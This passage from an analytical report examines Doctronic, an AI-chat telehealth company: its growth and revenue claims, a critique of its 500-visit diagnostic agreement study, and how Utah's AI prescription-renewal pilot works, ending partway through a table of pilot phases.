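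DaSilva told Fierce Healthcare that Summer Health would move to AI triage under Doctronic, with a pediatrician available if needed. Doctronic (2026) describes the same terms as for adults in its own account of the purchase, with a free chat and then a video visit for $39 or a copay. A family that rarely needs a doctor will pay less than before, but one that wants a pediatrician's opinion every month could pay nearly twice as much unless it has insurance or the old memberships continue. The doctor may not always be a pediatrician, since Pennic reported that general practitioners would also take these cases.

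Summer Health's whole team moved to Doctronic, where DaSilva now runs partnerships with businesses. Pavelle said that Doctronic's existing guidelines covered primary and urgent care, and that the company was writing pediatric ones based on Summer Health's. Doctronic also plans to use Summer Health's 100,000 text conversations to develop AI models for pediatrics. These could be useful because parents describe symptoms differently from textbooks, saying that a baby is "not himself" or that a rash "looks angry." Pennic describes the conversations as anonymized. It isn't clear whether Doctronic's promise never to train on user data covers them, since the parents were texting Summer Health.

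Doctronic's terms of service conflict with its new pediatric business. The company has revised them since it bought Summer Health, whose medical group they now list among the affiliated practices. But they still forbid users to give Doctronic personal information about anyone under 18 "for any reason," and direct parents to a qualified pediatrician for any concern about a child's health. A parent might describe a rash in the chat without identifying the child, but could hardly do so in a video visit that ends with a prescription.

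## How fast has Doctronic grown, by its own figures?

In March 2026, Doctronic reported that its revenue had grown 15-fold in less than six months, to an annual rate of at least $10 million, and that it had more than 300,000 visitors a week. Nearly all the published growth figures come from the company, its founders or its investors. As a private company, Doctronic doesn't have to publish its accounts. It uses several terms for the activity it counts, including conversations, consultations, encounters and visits, and usually doesn't define them.

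### Conversations and users

Doctronic has updated its running total of AI conversations more often than any other figure. Its *About* page, as it appeared online in July 2025, put the total at 11.5 million "consultations." By September it was 15 million, with more than 1 million users, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AI Healthcare Platform Doctronic Raises Funding to Expand Access and Services* (2025). In July 2026, Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company had reached 30 million interactions and nearly 3 million unique users. Pennic included doctor visits in the 30 million, but there are too few to change the total much.

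In March 2026, Doctronic claimed to have "helped" 24 million, according to Telecare Aware's *‘AI doctor’ Doctronic raises $40M Series B, but faces controversy*. That figure fits as a number of conversations, but it can't be a number of different people, since Oskowitz counted nearly 3 million users four months later. Telecare Aware also reports that Sergei Polevikov, who writes the newsletter AI Health Uncut, argued that Doctronic's website traffic was too low to support the claim. Website traffic leaves out people who use the phone apps, so it isn't enough on its own to show whether the claim is true.

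| Date | AI conversations so far | Users |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 11.5 million | Not given |
| September 2025 | 15 million | More than 1 million in total |
| March 2026 | 24 million "helped" | More than 300,000 visitors a week |
| July 2026 | 30 million | Nearly 3 million in total |

Between September 2025 and July 2026, the total rose by about 330,000 conversations a week. When Union Square Ventures announced its seed investment, it counted ten million conversations over a year, or about 190,000 a week. If the 24 million figure was current in March, the pace was about the same before and after. Use of the chatbot seems to have grown quickly in 2025 and then held fairly steady.

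In October 2025, Pavelle told AlleyWatch that Doctronic would reach 30 million AI consultations within six months "pretty easily," but the company did not announce that number until nine months after the interview. He also spoke of "tens of millions of consults with millions of users," although the article's figures were 15 million consultations and 1 million users.

The weekly figures are harder to compare. Doctronic's undated *Press & Media* page claims "weekly users in the tens of thousands" but also says that tens of thousands use the AI every day. The headline of the March 2026 press release gives more than 300,000 weekly "users," but the text below it calls them "unique weekly visitors." A visitor may read one page and leave without using the chat. Because the chat requires no account, Doctronic probably counts browsers or devices, so someone who uses both a phone and a laptop would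 count twice.

By its own totals, Doctronic gained at most 2 million users between September and July, or about 44,000 a week. If 300,000 people visited each week, either most of them had used the service before or many never started a chat. The second seems more likely, since people can read the site's health articles without chatting.

According to TBPN Digest, Oskowitz has also said that users routinely use the AI 10 times a day, with questions they would never take to a doctor, such as what to eat for high cholesterol. If all 300,000 weekly visitors did that on just one day a week, that would be 3 million interactions, nine times the actual number. Either few people use it that heavily or he was counting single questions rather than conversations.

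### What Doctronic means by a visit

When it raised its Series A in September 2025, Doctronic said it was handling 50,000 visits a week, according to PYMNTS's *Doctronic Raises $20 Million for AI-Powered Health Guidance Platform*. Union Square Ventures had earlier called them "medical visits," but the figure must have counted something other than appointments with doctors, because Pavelle's goal for the following six months was 50,000 "human doctor visits." At $39 each, 50,000 appointments a week would also bring in more than $100 million a year.

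The weekly visit figure doesn't match the number of AI conversations either. Union Square Ventures gave 50,000 visits a week, or 2.6 million a year, alongside ten million conversations in a year. Perhaps a typical visitor held several conversations in one sitting. In March 2026, Entrepreneur Loop was still repeating the 50,000 visits, along with the 15 million conversations and 1 million users, as if they were current.

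The clearest figure for the paid service comes from Oskowitz, who told Fierce Healthcare in July 2026 that it was doing "tens of thousands of doctor visits a month," which means at least 20,000.

### Revenue

Annualized revenue is the revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $833,000 in one month has annualized revenue of about $10 million, even if it sold almost nothing before. Doctronic has not said which period it used. A winter month would inflate the figure, because colds and flu send more people to urgent care.

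Doctronic described its annualized revenue as "8-figure," meaning somewhere from $10 million to just under $100 million. The low end is more likely. According to Entrepreneur Loop, STAT reported that the company was on track to earn more than $10 million in 2026, and Telecare Aware also gives $10 million as the company's own claim. The $10 million figure is a forecast of full-year sales, not an annualized rate.

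If the annual rate was $10 million after growing 15-fold, it started at about $670,000, or about $56,000 a month. Doctronic had offered visits with human clinicians only since January 2025, so it was growing from a very small base.

An annualized rate can be far above actual sales when revenue is growing quickly. Suppose Doctronic's monthly revenue grew by about 57% every month, from $56,000 in September 2025 to $833,000 in March 2026. If no earlier month's revenue was higher than September's, sales for the 12 months through March would total less than $2.5 million. Annualized revenue in March would be four times as much.

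In the same example, Doctronic would bring in $1.7 million in the first three months of 2026 and another $7.5 million over the next nine if revenue stayed at March's level, for a total of $9.2 million. Modest growth after March would therefore be enough to pass $10 million. Either the 2026 forecast was cautious or the company expected its growth to slow sharply.

If all $10 million of this revenue came from $39 visits, Doctronic would need about 256,000 visits a year. That is 21,000 a month, or 14 a day for each of its 50 doctors, weekends included. This is only an illustration, but it is consistent with the "tens of thousands" a month that Oskowitz reported in July.

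An insured visit brings in a copay plus whatever the insurer pays, which may total more or less than $39. Pavelle also listed business contracts and prescription services as sources of revenue. According to Sacra's *Doctronic*, most revenue comes directly from consumers, but that account predates the Series B and may understate the share from business contracts.

Doctronic hasn't published how many of its free users go on to pay. On the same assumption that all revenue comes from $39 visits, visits would have risen from about 1,400 a month in September 2025 to 21,000 in March 2026. AI conversations stayed at around 1.4 million a month, so the share that led to a paid visit would have risen from 0.1% to 1.5%. Doctronic would then have grown mainly by getting more of its users to see a doctor, rather than by attracting more users. That conclusion would be weaker if some of the revenue came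 from large business contracts.

The Utah service probably contributes very little revenue. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal there, so it would need 25,000 renewals a year to bring in $100,000, or 1% of $10 million. Those renewals also took up clinicians' time, because the pilot was still in Phase One in March 2026, according to the STAT newsletter *Buzzy AI doctor startup raises funds, will meet FDA* (Aguilar, 2026). Doctronic has not published its revenue from Utah.

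### Returning patients

In its Series B announcement, Doctronic said that its "repeat patient rate" had nearly tripled since the Series A. It also quoted Oskowitz as saying that "monthly repeat physician visits have nearly tripled." The rate is a share of patients, while Oskowitz appears to be giving a number of visits.

The difference matters a lot when a company is growing quickly. Suppose Doctronic started with 1,000 doctor visits a month, 100 of them by returning patients, and grew to 15,000. If the number of repeat visits tripled to 300, the repeat share would have fallen from 10% to 2%. If the share tripled to 30%, there would be 4,500 repeat visits, 45 times as many as before. Both claims can be true only if total visits barely changed, in which case the 15-fold revenue growth came from something other than more visits, or if the company defines "repeat" differently in each claim.

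Some increase was almost inevitable because the paid service was only eight months old at the time of the Series A, and few people had yet had a reason to return. Repeat visits are also an ambiguous sign of satisfaction, since patients return both when they liked the doctor and when the treatment didn't work. Pavelle also cites a net promoter score in the high 60s. This score is the percentage of customers who would strongly recommend a service minus the percentage who probably wouldn't. He did not say how many people answered or whether they had used the free chat or seen a doctor.

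### Are the doctors ten times as efficient?

TBPN Digest's summary of Oskowitz's interview gives a tenfold improvement, which doesn't fit his own figure of 15 or more patients an hour instead of four. A tenfold improvement would mean 40 patients an hour, or 90 seconds each. "Ten times" may have been a loose phrase, either his or the summary's.

Cost doesn't explain the gap. Union Square Ventures had claimed that Doctronic delivers care at a tenth of the traditional cost, a 90% reduction. But if a doctor earns the same hourly pay and sees 15 patients instead of four, the cost of the doctor's time per patient falls by only 73%.

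It is also unclear which doctors Doctronic's are being compared with, because the summary refers to traditional telehealth in one place and traditional practice in another. A doctor in an office may examine a patient with several chronic diseases, while many of Doctronic's patients have a single complaint such as a sore throat. The fairest comparison would be with other telehealth doctors who treat similar problems.

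Doctronic has not published data on how long its doctors spend with patients. The closest figure comes from Oskowitz, who said in the Series A press release that it takes patients less than 20 minutes on average to chat with the AI and see a clinician. The median AI session in the company's study lasted 8.4 minutes, which leaves roughly 11 minutes for the wait and the video visit together. The visit itself could therefore last four minutes or 10.

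The revenue figures don't support Doctronic's claim either. In the illustration above, each doctor has 14 visits a day, which would take less than an hour at 15 patients an hour, or three and a half hours at four an hour. Fifty full-time doctors could handle that many visits without AI. Some of the 50 may work part-time, and a service open all night has to pay doctors to wait for patients. To support its claim, Doctronic would need to publish its visits per paid hour, including the time doctors spend on notes, test results and follow-up.

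### Costs and profit

Doctronic has not published audited accounts or a profit or loss figure. Pavelle has said the video visits are profitable, but the company could still be losing money overall after its other expenses. According to Sacra, Doctronic's costs include cloud computing, medical data, payments to doctors, and licenses for AI models from providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The free chats are part of those costs. At 330,000 conversations a week, annual revenue of $10 million comes to about 58 cents per conversation. From that, Doctronic has to pay for the AI, the doctors, its other staff and its advertising.

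## What does Doctronic's study of 500 patient visits show?

Hayat and colleagues reported in July 2025 that, in 500 urgent-care visits, Doctronic's AI and a human clinician gave the same top diagnosis 81% of the time and compatible treatment plans 99.2% of the time. The clinicians had received the AI's note before they met the patient, so the study shows that clinicians who could read the AI's work mostly agreed with it, but it doesn't measure how often the AI was right.

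### How the researchers compared the AI with clinicians

The visits took place in the first week of March 2025. Each patient first chatted with the AI, which wrote a SOAP note, and then saw a clinician by video. Doctronic had trained the clinicians on its system and gave them the AI's note beforehand. They could use or ignore the note and ask the patient anything. The researchers later compared the AI's note with the clinician's for each visit.

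"Autonomous," in the study's title, means that the AI took the patient's history and wrote its note without human help. No patient received treatment based only on the AI's output.

The 500 visits were consecutive, except that the researchers left out duplicates, incomplete transcripts and visits that lacked either note. They don't report how many visits they dropped, which could matter because chats that broke down halfway would have been excluded. The study also leaves out people who used the free chat and never booked a doctor.

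The patients' median age was 39, and 57% were women. Sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis were the most common complaints. Just over half the patients had two or more chronic conditions, but only 3% of the cases scored as highly complex. The AI's main diagnoses fell into more than 100 categories, so most conditions came up only a few times.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 for most of the judging. For each pair of notes, it assessed whether the main diagnoses matched, whether any of the AI's top four diagnoses matched the clinician's, and whether the treatment plans were compatible. It also scored the notes' overall similarity from 0 to 10. The researchers ran the model several times and used the consensus. While developing the prompts, they had people check a random selection of pairs.

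A board-certified physician then reviewed the pairs whose top diagnoses GPT-4 considered different, and decided whether they did differ and, if so, which was more likely to be correct. The researchers gave up on hiding which note was the AI's because its notes were so uniform that anyone could recognize them after a few pairs.

Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians in Real-World Test* (2025) claims that the evaluators, human physicians included, "didn't know which notes came from which source." But according to the preprint, the physician did know. GPT-4 was not fully blinded either, because the prompt for the similarity score mentioned that Doctronic had written one of the notes, and the prompt's sample answer identified which one.

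### The results

| Measure | Visits | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same top diagnosis | 405 of 500 | 81% | 77.1% to 84.5% |
| A match among the top four diagnoses | 477 of 500 | 95.4% | 93.3% to 97.0% |
| Compatible treatment plans | 496 of 500 | 99.2% | 98.1% to 99.8% |
| Invented diagnosis or unsupported treatment | 0 of 500 | 0% | Up to 0.7% |

The confidence intervals reflect only random variation from sampling 500 visits. They don't account for errors by GPT-4 or for any influence the AI's notes had on the clinicians who read them.

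Among the mismatches, the physician preferred the AI's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in 9. In another 36, the two diagnoses were actually the same. For example, a clinician had written "viral infection" where the AI had written "viral pharyngitis" (a viral sore throat). In the last 17, the physician couldn't decide. The AI tended to do better where there was an established protocol, or where the complaint was unusual for urgent care. The clinicians did better when a patient had a familiar illness along with distracting complaints, which they were more willing to set aside.

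These cases add up to 97, but 500 minus 405 is 95. Hayat and colleagues don't explain the difference. If 97 is correct, the top diagnoses matched in 403 visits, or 80.6%, which still rounds to 81%.

The paper has other small errors of this kind. The main results list 20 cases of influenza, but the appendix lists 22. The paper also reports 19 visits in which the plans matched but none of the top four diagnoses did. There were 23 visits without a diagnostic match and four with incompatible plans, so 19 would be right if all four were among the 23. But two of the four appear in the appendix, and the diagnoses matched in both, so the correct number is at least 21. These errors don't change the main results, but a careful reviewer would probably have caught them.

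The summary of the mismatches is more misleading. According to the abstract, the diagnoses were "equivalent" in all the cases where neither side did better. Those cases include the 17 that the physician couldn't decide. Counting the 36 differently worded diagnoses as matches raises the agreement rate to about 88% and leaves 61 real disagreements. The AI did better in 57% of those and the clinician in 15%, and the physician couldn't decide the other 28%.

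That is the study's most favorable result for Doctronic, and it depends on one reviewer who knew which note came from the AI. The researchers don't name the reviewer or say whether that person worked for Doctronic. The reviewer also compared notes, which are an imperfect guide to how well someone reasoned. Clinicians often wrote "See intake" instead of repeating a history the AI had already taken, so their notes look thin next to the AI's full account even if they thought the case through carefully.

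### What counted as a match

To their credit, the researchers published their prompts, which show how loosely two notes could match. GPT-4 was supposed to count two diagnoses as a match if one was a more specific form of the other, a complication of it, or an overlapping condition in the same part of the body. One example pairs "leg swelling" with deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs and kill. Leg swelling has many harmless causes, so a clinician who writes only "leg swelling" has not diagnosed a clot.

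The rules for treatment plans were similarly generous. Two plans could match even if only one called for a test before treatment. They could also match if one was a single phrase and the other a detailed list, as long as the general approach was similar.

In one visit in the appendix, a 41-year-old woman had a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. The AI listed a viral infection as the first possible diagnosis and strep throat as the third, and suggested a strep test, with amoxicillin if it was positive. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just come down with strep, diagnosed strep and decided to treat it. GPT-4 rated the top diagnoses as different and the plans as compatible. But under "Plan," the clinician had written "Reviewed plan of care from intake with patient," so GPT-4 was comparing the AI's plan with a reference to that same plan. The researchers don't report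 how many of the 496 plans rated compatible were compared with a note like this.

GPT-4's ratings were also sometimes too strict. A 34-year-old man with chronic acid reflux had trouble swallowing. The AI and the clinician each identified a possible narrowing of the esophagus. Both recommended an endoscopy and continued treatment with an acid-reducing drug, but GPT-4 rated their plans incompatible.

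Compatible plans are also easier to reach in urgent care than in many other settings. iatroX's *Doctronic's "Autonomous AI Doctor" Claims* points out that many common complaints lead to the same advice, such as reassurance and fluids, so an AI can recommend the right plan despite a wrong diagnosis. iatroX sells a competing tool for clinicians, but the argument is sound and helps explain how the plans could match in 99.2% of visits when the top diagnoses matched in only 81%.

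The study didn't measure how often two clinicians would agree if they saw the same patient separately. They would disagree on some diagnoses too, so it's hard to tell whether 81% is high or low.

The similarity scores are less impressive than the agreement rates, averaging 6.1 out of 10, which the scoring guide defines as "moderate differences." On average, paired notes shared fewer than 9% of their words. The researchers also used language models to compare the notes by meaning, which gave average scores between 0.69 and 0.89, where 1 means identical. They took this as evidence that the notes expressed the same content in different words. However, they didn't compare notes about different patients, and short notes about two patients with sore throats might score nearly as high.

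### What zero invented diagnoses can rule out

Hayat and colleagues found no hallucinations in the 500 visits, defining a hallucination as a diagnosis or treatment that the patient's transcript doesn't support. The true rate could well be above zero, but it is unlikely to exceed roughly 0.6%, or 1 in 170. If the AI hallucinated in a fraction *p* of visits, the chance of seeing no hallucinations in 500 would be (1 − *p*)^500, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. The researchers give a slightly more cautious limit of 0.7%.

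Doctronic handles about 330,000 conversations a week. If 0.6% of them included an invented diagnosis or treatment, that would be about 2,000 a week. This is an upper limit, and the real number could be far lower, but 500 visits are too few to show that it is.

The calculation also assumes that someone checked all 500 visits properly. The published GPT-4 prompts contain no instruction to look for hallucinations, and the physician reviewed only the 97 mismatches. The researchers don't explain how they checked the rest. If only those 97 visits were properly checked, the upper limit would be about 3%.

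The definition is also narrow. It excludes both omissions, such as the antibiotic missing from the AI's note on the nurse with thrush, and invented observations. In the realtor's note, the AI wrote "Patient appears in general good health" under examination findings, although it had only exchanged text messages with her. The phrase may loosely summarize her history, and it did no harm here, but a doctor could easily read it as something that someone had seen. Doctronic claims more than the study tested when it tells readers that the AI never invented symptoms.

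### Did the clinicians follow the AI's lead?

People who see an answer before working out their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. The researchers list anchoring as a limitation of the study and suggest that a future study include clinicians who haven't seen the AI's note.

The problem is worth taking seriously because all four of the clinicians' notes in the appendix refer to the AI's intake. Doctronic also quotes a clinician who compared the AI's notes to having "the best chief resident in the world" prepare each case, which suggests that the clinician relied on them.

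Research on another system suggests how large the effect could be. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested Google's AMIE, which chatted with patients before urgent-care appointments. Physicians completed 44 surveys about visits where they could read the AI's transcript or summary beforehand. In 57% of the surveys, they thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did, and in 18% they thought it had not. The changes didn't necessarily affect the diagnosis, and some were probably improvements. Still, if Doctronic's clinicians responded similarly, their conclusions were far from independent of the AI's.

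The clinicians could also see the patient and ask more questions. This lowered agreement because they sometimes disagreed with the AI based on information it didn't have, as in the strep case. The study can't separate this effect from anchoring, so the agreement rate with independent clinicians could be higher or lower than 81%.

A larger study, of 102,059 virtual primary care visits, had the same problem. Clinicians could see the AI's suggestions. They chose its top diagnosis in 60.9% of visits and one of its suggestions in 84.2%, according to *Mayo study* in Becker's Hospital Review. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, concluded that the study's main result was agreement between clinicians and the AI, not an unbiased measure of accuracy.

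That study came out in 2023 and was about 200 times the size of Doctronic's. Doctronic's claim to the "first large-scale validation of an autonomous AI doctor" is therefore defensible only if "autonomous" excludes the earlier system. Both systems interviewed patients on their own and then passed them to a clinician.

### Agreement and correctness

The researchers had neither test results nor patient follow-up, so they couldn't tell whether a diagnosis was right, and they acknowledge that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy." In their conclusion, they make the much bolder claim that Doctronic can "autonomously and safely assess" urgent-care patients. Hayat and colleagues are a little more careful in the version on the medical preprint server medRxiv. In the abstract's conclusion there, they leave out the claim that the AI sometimes outperformed clinicians and say only that such systems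 "can achieve" comparable decisions.

One case in the study's appendix is a 42-year-old woman with constant pain in her left side, which she rated 7 out of 10. She had finished antibiotics for a urinary tract infection a week earlier. The AI suspected kidney stones or a kidney infection and recommended urine tests, blood tests and scans. The clinician wrote "flank pain," suggested ibuprofen, and told her to watch for fever, blood or a return of the infection. The reviewer preferred the AI's note, which seems reasonable, since an untreated kidney infection can spread to the blood. But the study doesn't record what happened to her, and the pain may have gone away the next day.

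The biggest gap in the study's safety evidence is that the physician did not review cases GPT-4 recorded as matches. Hayat and colleagues report that the AI made no potentially harmful errors in the mismatched pairs, but a mistake that the clinician shared, or copied from the AI's note, would be among the matches. For example, if the AI had also given only "flank pain" as its top diagnosis, GPT-4 would probably have recorded a match, and the physician would never have seen the case.

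A study of K Health's AI, which the preprint cites for comparison, dealt with this better. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 virtual urgent-care visits at Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles. Physicians graded every case in which the AI and the treating physician disagreed, and a random 85 of the 262 in which the two agreed. At least two physicians graded each case, and a third joined when the grades were far apart.

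The graders rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating physicians' in 67.1%. They rated 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' potentially harmful. In about 5% of visits, both the AI and the physician received one of the two lowest grades, "inadequate" or "potentially harmful," and Doctronic's method could easily miss cases like these. The physicians did better when patients changed their story between the chat and the video visit, which is similar to what happened with the realtor.

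K Health's AI agreed with the physicians in 56.8% of visits, but this doesn't show that it is worse than Doctronic's, because the K Health study defined a match more strictly. Zeltzer and colleagues counted a match only if the diagnosis group, the type and dose of any drug, the lab tests and the referrals all agreed. Ibuprofen and naproxen would be a mismatch by that standard, but Doctronic's prompt gives them as an example of a match.

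The K Health study has its own weaknesses. The company paid for it, and its employees took part in the grading. The graders knew which recommendations came from the AI, and they had no data on how patients fared. The study also left out 133 visits in which the AI withheld its recommendations because its confidence was too low. But it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, and researchers outside the company led the interpretation of the results.

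The study's eight authors all disclosed that they own equity in Doctronic. The company also credits "researchers from the University of California San Francisco," but the only author with a UCSF affiliation is Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder. The authors' financial stake doesn't make the results wrong, but it matters because they wrote the rules for what counted as a match. An outside team could reuse the prompts, but it would need the 500 pairs of notes to check the results, and the preprint includes only four pairs.

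### Peer review and later evidence

The study doesn't seem to have been peer reviewed. Hayat and colleagues submitted the preprint on June 27, 2025, and in March 2026 its record still listed only the first version and no journal. Doctronic's own article about the study, updated in July 2026, doesn't mention a journal either.

The software has changed since the study. By January 2026, Doctronic was offering to store users' health records and remember them between chats, which the preprint doesn't describe. The current version may well be better than the one from March 2025, but the company has not published a newer agreement rate for its diagnoses.

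Even a perfect result in urgent care, where the AI has to work out what is wrong, would be weak evidence about how well it handles prescription renewals. In a renewal, someone has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the AI has to notice whether anything has changed that makes the drug unsafe. A few of the 500 patients had high blood pressure or an underactive thyroid as their main diagnosis, and some of them may have wanted a renewal, but the researchers don't report on renewals separately. For renewals, the antibiotic that the AI missed in the nurse's case is more worrying than the 19% of visits with a different top diagnosis, because a safe renewal depends on knowing what else the patient takes.

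Doctronic doesn't appear to have published a later study of its diagnoses. The closest thing to newer evidence is Utah's data on renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that clinicians agreed with the AI's recommendation in most cases. Those clinicians were also reviewing a recommendation the AI had already made.

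## How does Doctronic renew a prescription in Utah?

A Utah resident who has run out of refills can ask Doctronic's AI for another 30, 60 or 90 days of the same medicine. Most of the procedure involves checking the patient's identity, the old prescription, and whether anything has since made the drug unsafe. In the latest phase the state has publicly confirmed, a clinician also had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

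### One request, step by step

The steps below show how the man who takes lisinopril for his blood pressure would renew his prescription when he has no refills left. They come from the proposal Doctronic wrote for its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and the live service may differ in places.

The patient starts on Doctronic's website. The software checks that he is physically in Utah, according to a Politico report relayed by TownLift's *Utah’s new health pilot puts AI in charge of some prescription refills* (2026). Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* also requires him to live in the state and use a pharmacy there.

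Before the AI discusses the prescription, Doctronic must give the patient its name and contact details and tell them that they are dealing with an AI. It must also explain how it will use and share their data, and how they can complain to the state. The patient can't continue until they confirm that they have seen this information.

Next he creates a free account and proves his identity through an outside service, probably CLEAR or ID.me. The service has to meet a federal standard called IAL2, which requires evidence, such as a government ID, that ties the account to a real person. The identity check also stops people from opening several accounts to collect the same medicine more than once.

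He then photographs his pill bottle or an old prescription label. Image-recognition software reads the drug and dose and compares the name on the label with his verified identity. If the software can't read the label or match the name, the process ends with an apology and an email address for technical support, and he isn't sent to a doctor.

A patient may photograph a genuine label that is out of date, for example if his doctor doubled the dose last month and he used the old bottle. Doctronic therefore checks Surescripts, the network that shows which medicines he has been getting, and passes the case to a Utah-licensed clinician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) describes patients choosing from a list of their past prescriptions, so the live service may run this check earlier than the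 proposal suggests.

The medical interview covers eight topics. The AI confirms exactly what the patient takes and why, then asks whether the drug is working and whether he has noticed side effects. It checks his other medicines and supplements for interactions, and asks about allergies, related symptoms, recent changes in his health, and whether he has had the right lab tests.

Doctronic hasn't published the questions it asks about each drug. For lisinopril, a careful clinician would ask about a dry cough and about swelling of the lips or face, a rare but dangerous reaction. They would also ask about potassium supplements and the patient's latest kidney and potassium tests, because the drug can raise potassium and affect the kidneys.

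The Surescripts query could catch drugs like the antibiotic that the AI missed in the case of the nurse with thrush, since a pharmacy would normally have a record of it. But the query won't show the ibuprofen that a man with high blood pressure bought at a supermarket, and the proposal doesn't require proof that he had his blood tests, so the AI depends on what he tells it about both. The State of Utah has since listed "improved EHR and continuity of care requirements" among its changes to the pilot.

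If the patient's answers fit the guidelines, the AI recommends the renewal. Otherwise it escalates the case to a physician. The proposal calls for escalation when a case is too complex, when information conflicts, or when the patient may be having a complication from the drug, but it doesn't give the thresholds. The patient can also ask for a human at any point, without giving a reason. A separate language model reviews the conversations for errors.

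Each renewal arrives at the pharmacy with a label showing that it came from an AI. The pharmacist can send it back to a Doctronic physician before dispensing the medication.

Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to Techdatorom's *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals* (2026), and later made the service free. It was never allowed to charge for the account or the identity check. Patients still pay the pharmacy for the medicine.

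### What the AI may renew

The AI may renew only medicines on its formulary, and only at the dose and frequency a clinician has already set. The signed agreement lists 192 medicines in nine groups.

| Group in the signed formulary | Medicines | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammation and pain | 50 | Albuterol, ibuprofen, prednisone |
| Cardiovascular | 42 | Lisinopril, atorvastatin, furosemide |
| Digestion and nutrition | 32 | Omeprazole, folic acid |
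| Mental and brain health | 21 | Sertraline, donepezil |
| Women's health | 15 | Birth control pills, estradiol |
| Metabolic | 12 | Metformin, levothyroxine |
| Eyes | 8 | Latanoprost, timolol |
| Men's health | 7 | Tamsulosin, sildenafil |
| Blood clotting | 5 | Apixaban, clopidogrel |

The agreement rules out controlled substances. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* also excludes injectables and ADHD medicines. TownLift reports that pain management drugs are excluded too, but the formulary includes ibuprofen, naproxen, celecoxib and several other painkillers. Politico's original report probably referred to opioids, which are already excluded as controlled substances.

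The signed list gives drug names without doses or forms, so Doctronic's software must apply the ban on injectables separately. Medroxyprogesterone, for example, is a hormone that comes both as a tablet and as a contraceptive injection.

Utah has since removed two drugs from the list, flecainide and a headache medicine that contains butalbital. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announced the removals in its FAQ without giving reasons, but both drugs were strange choices for routine renewal. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones, especially in people with damaged hearts. Butalbital is a barbiturate, so it can cause dependence, and frequent use can make headaches worse.

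The two removals bring the list from 192 drugs to 190, the number Doctronic now gives. But the press was already reporting 190 in January 2026, while the health industry site HLTH counted 191. The state's slides for the medical board mention only one removal, so the two drugs probably came off the list at different times.

Some of the remaining medicines also need regular monitoring. Patients on hydroxychloroquine, for example, need eye examinations because long-term use can damage the retina. Donepezil and memantine treat dementia, and patients with dementia may not be able to answer the AI's questions reliably. The agreement has no separate procedure for either case, though Doctronic may have one in its internal guidelines.

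A patient can also renew only a limited number of times before seeing a clinician, in person or by video. The agreement leaves the limit to "the accepted standard of care" for each medicine. If the limit were three, the man on lisinopril could go nine months on 90-day renewals before he needed a visit.

### Whose name is on the prescription

Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name and NPI, the national number that identifies a health care provider. The physician works for Doctronic or under contract to it, and is usually not the one who first prescribed the drug. Doctronic told the state that its network had more than 100 physicians in Utah. That is twice as many doctors as Oskowitz later said the company employed nationwide, so most of them are presumably contractors.

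After Phase One, the named physician may not have been involved in the individual request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considers such a renewal approved "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system."

Under the agreement, the licensing division promises not to discipline a provider whose only part in the renewal is "being the named prescriber" and who has no direct contact with the patient. On a plain reading, a doctor who reviews a renewal in Phase One does more than that and can still be disciplined for approving a bad one.

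In Doctronic's case, the division has agreed not to enforce its licensing standards against a doctor who provides only a name. The standards still exist, but this agreement makes it hard to accept the office's assurance in its FAQ that the standards for the professionals responsible for an AI tool "are untouched."

### What the agreement waives and requires

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published the signed version of the agreement, although its heading is "draft agreement." It has a contract and three schedules. Schedule A sets out the waived rules, Schedule B contains Doctronic's proposal and safety protocol, and Schedule C is the formulary.

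Besides the waiver on unlicensed practice, Schedule A adapts the telehealth rules to an AI. Utah normally bars a telehealth provider who has no established relationship with a patient from prescribing based only on an online questionnaire or a history the patient supplied. Doctronic's AI counts as complying with this rule if it follows the steps in Schedule B, and as meeting the duty to refer patients elsewhere if it follows the escalation rules.

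Another waiver, which has received less attention, exempts Doctronic's AI from having to keep a medical record that the patient can see. Doctronic promises to log every decision so that reviewers can trace it, but these logs help the company and the state more than they help a patient who wants to show the renewal to his own doctor.

Doctronic must still follow privacy law, and the agreement adds further restrictions. The company may not sell users' data or use it for advertising or other commercial purposes, even after removing names. But its proposal includes plans for "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols," and the agreement doesn't explain how to distinguish improving the renewal service from commercial use.

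Doctronic has to report to the office every month. Each report must include:

- the number of renewals the AI accepted and denied
- how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed
- complaints and any harm to patients that Doctronic learns of
- observations from its physicians, and a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases with identifying details removed

A final report is due within 30 days of the agreement's end. Doctronic also agreed to share its benchmark results with the state medical board.

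The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has relaxed Doctronic's reporting requirements somewhat. After about three months of live service, the office had received two monthly reports. It wrote that it and Doctronic had agreed to start with core safety measures and add economic and public health data later. That order is reasonable, but it delays evidence on whether faster renewals help patients, which was the main argument for the program.

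The licensing division signed the agreement but, unlike the office and Doctronic, can't end it at will. If Doctronic breaks the terms, the office can ask for a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the agreement becomes void, and the division could enforce the ordinary rules again.

### The three phases

The signed agreement moves the AI from full review to spot checks as the number of patients grows.

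| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
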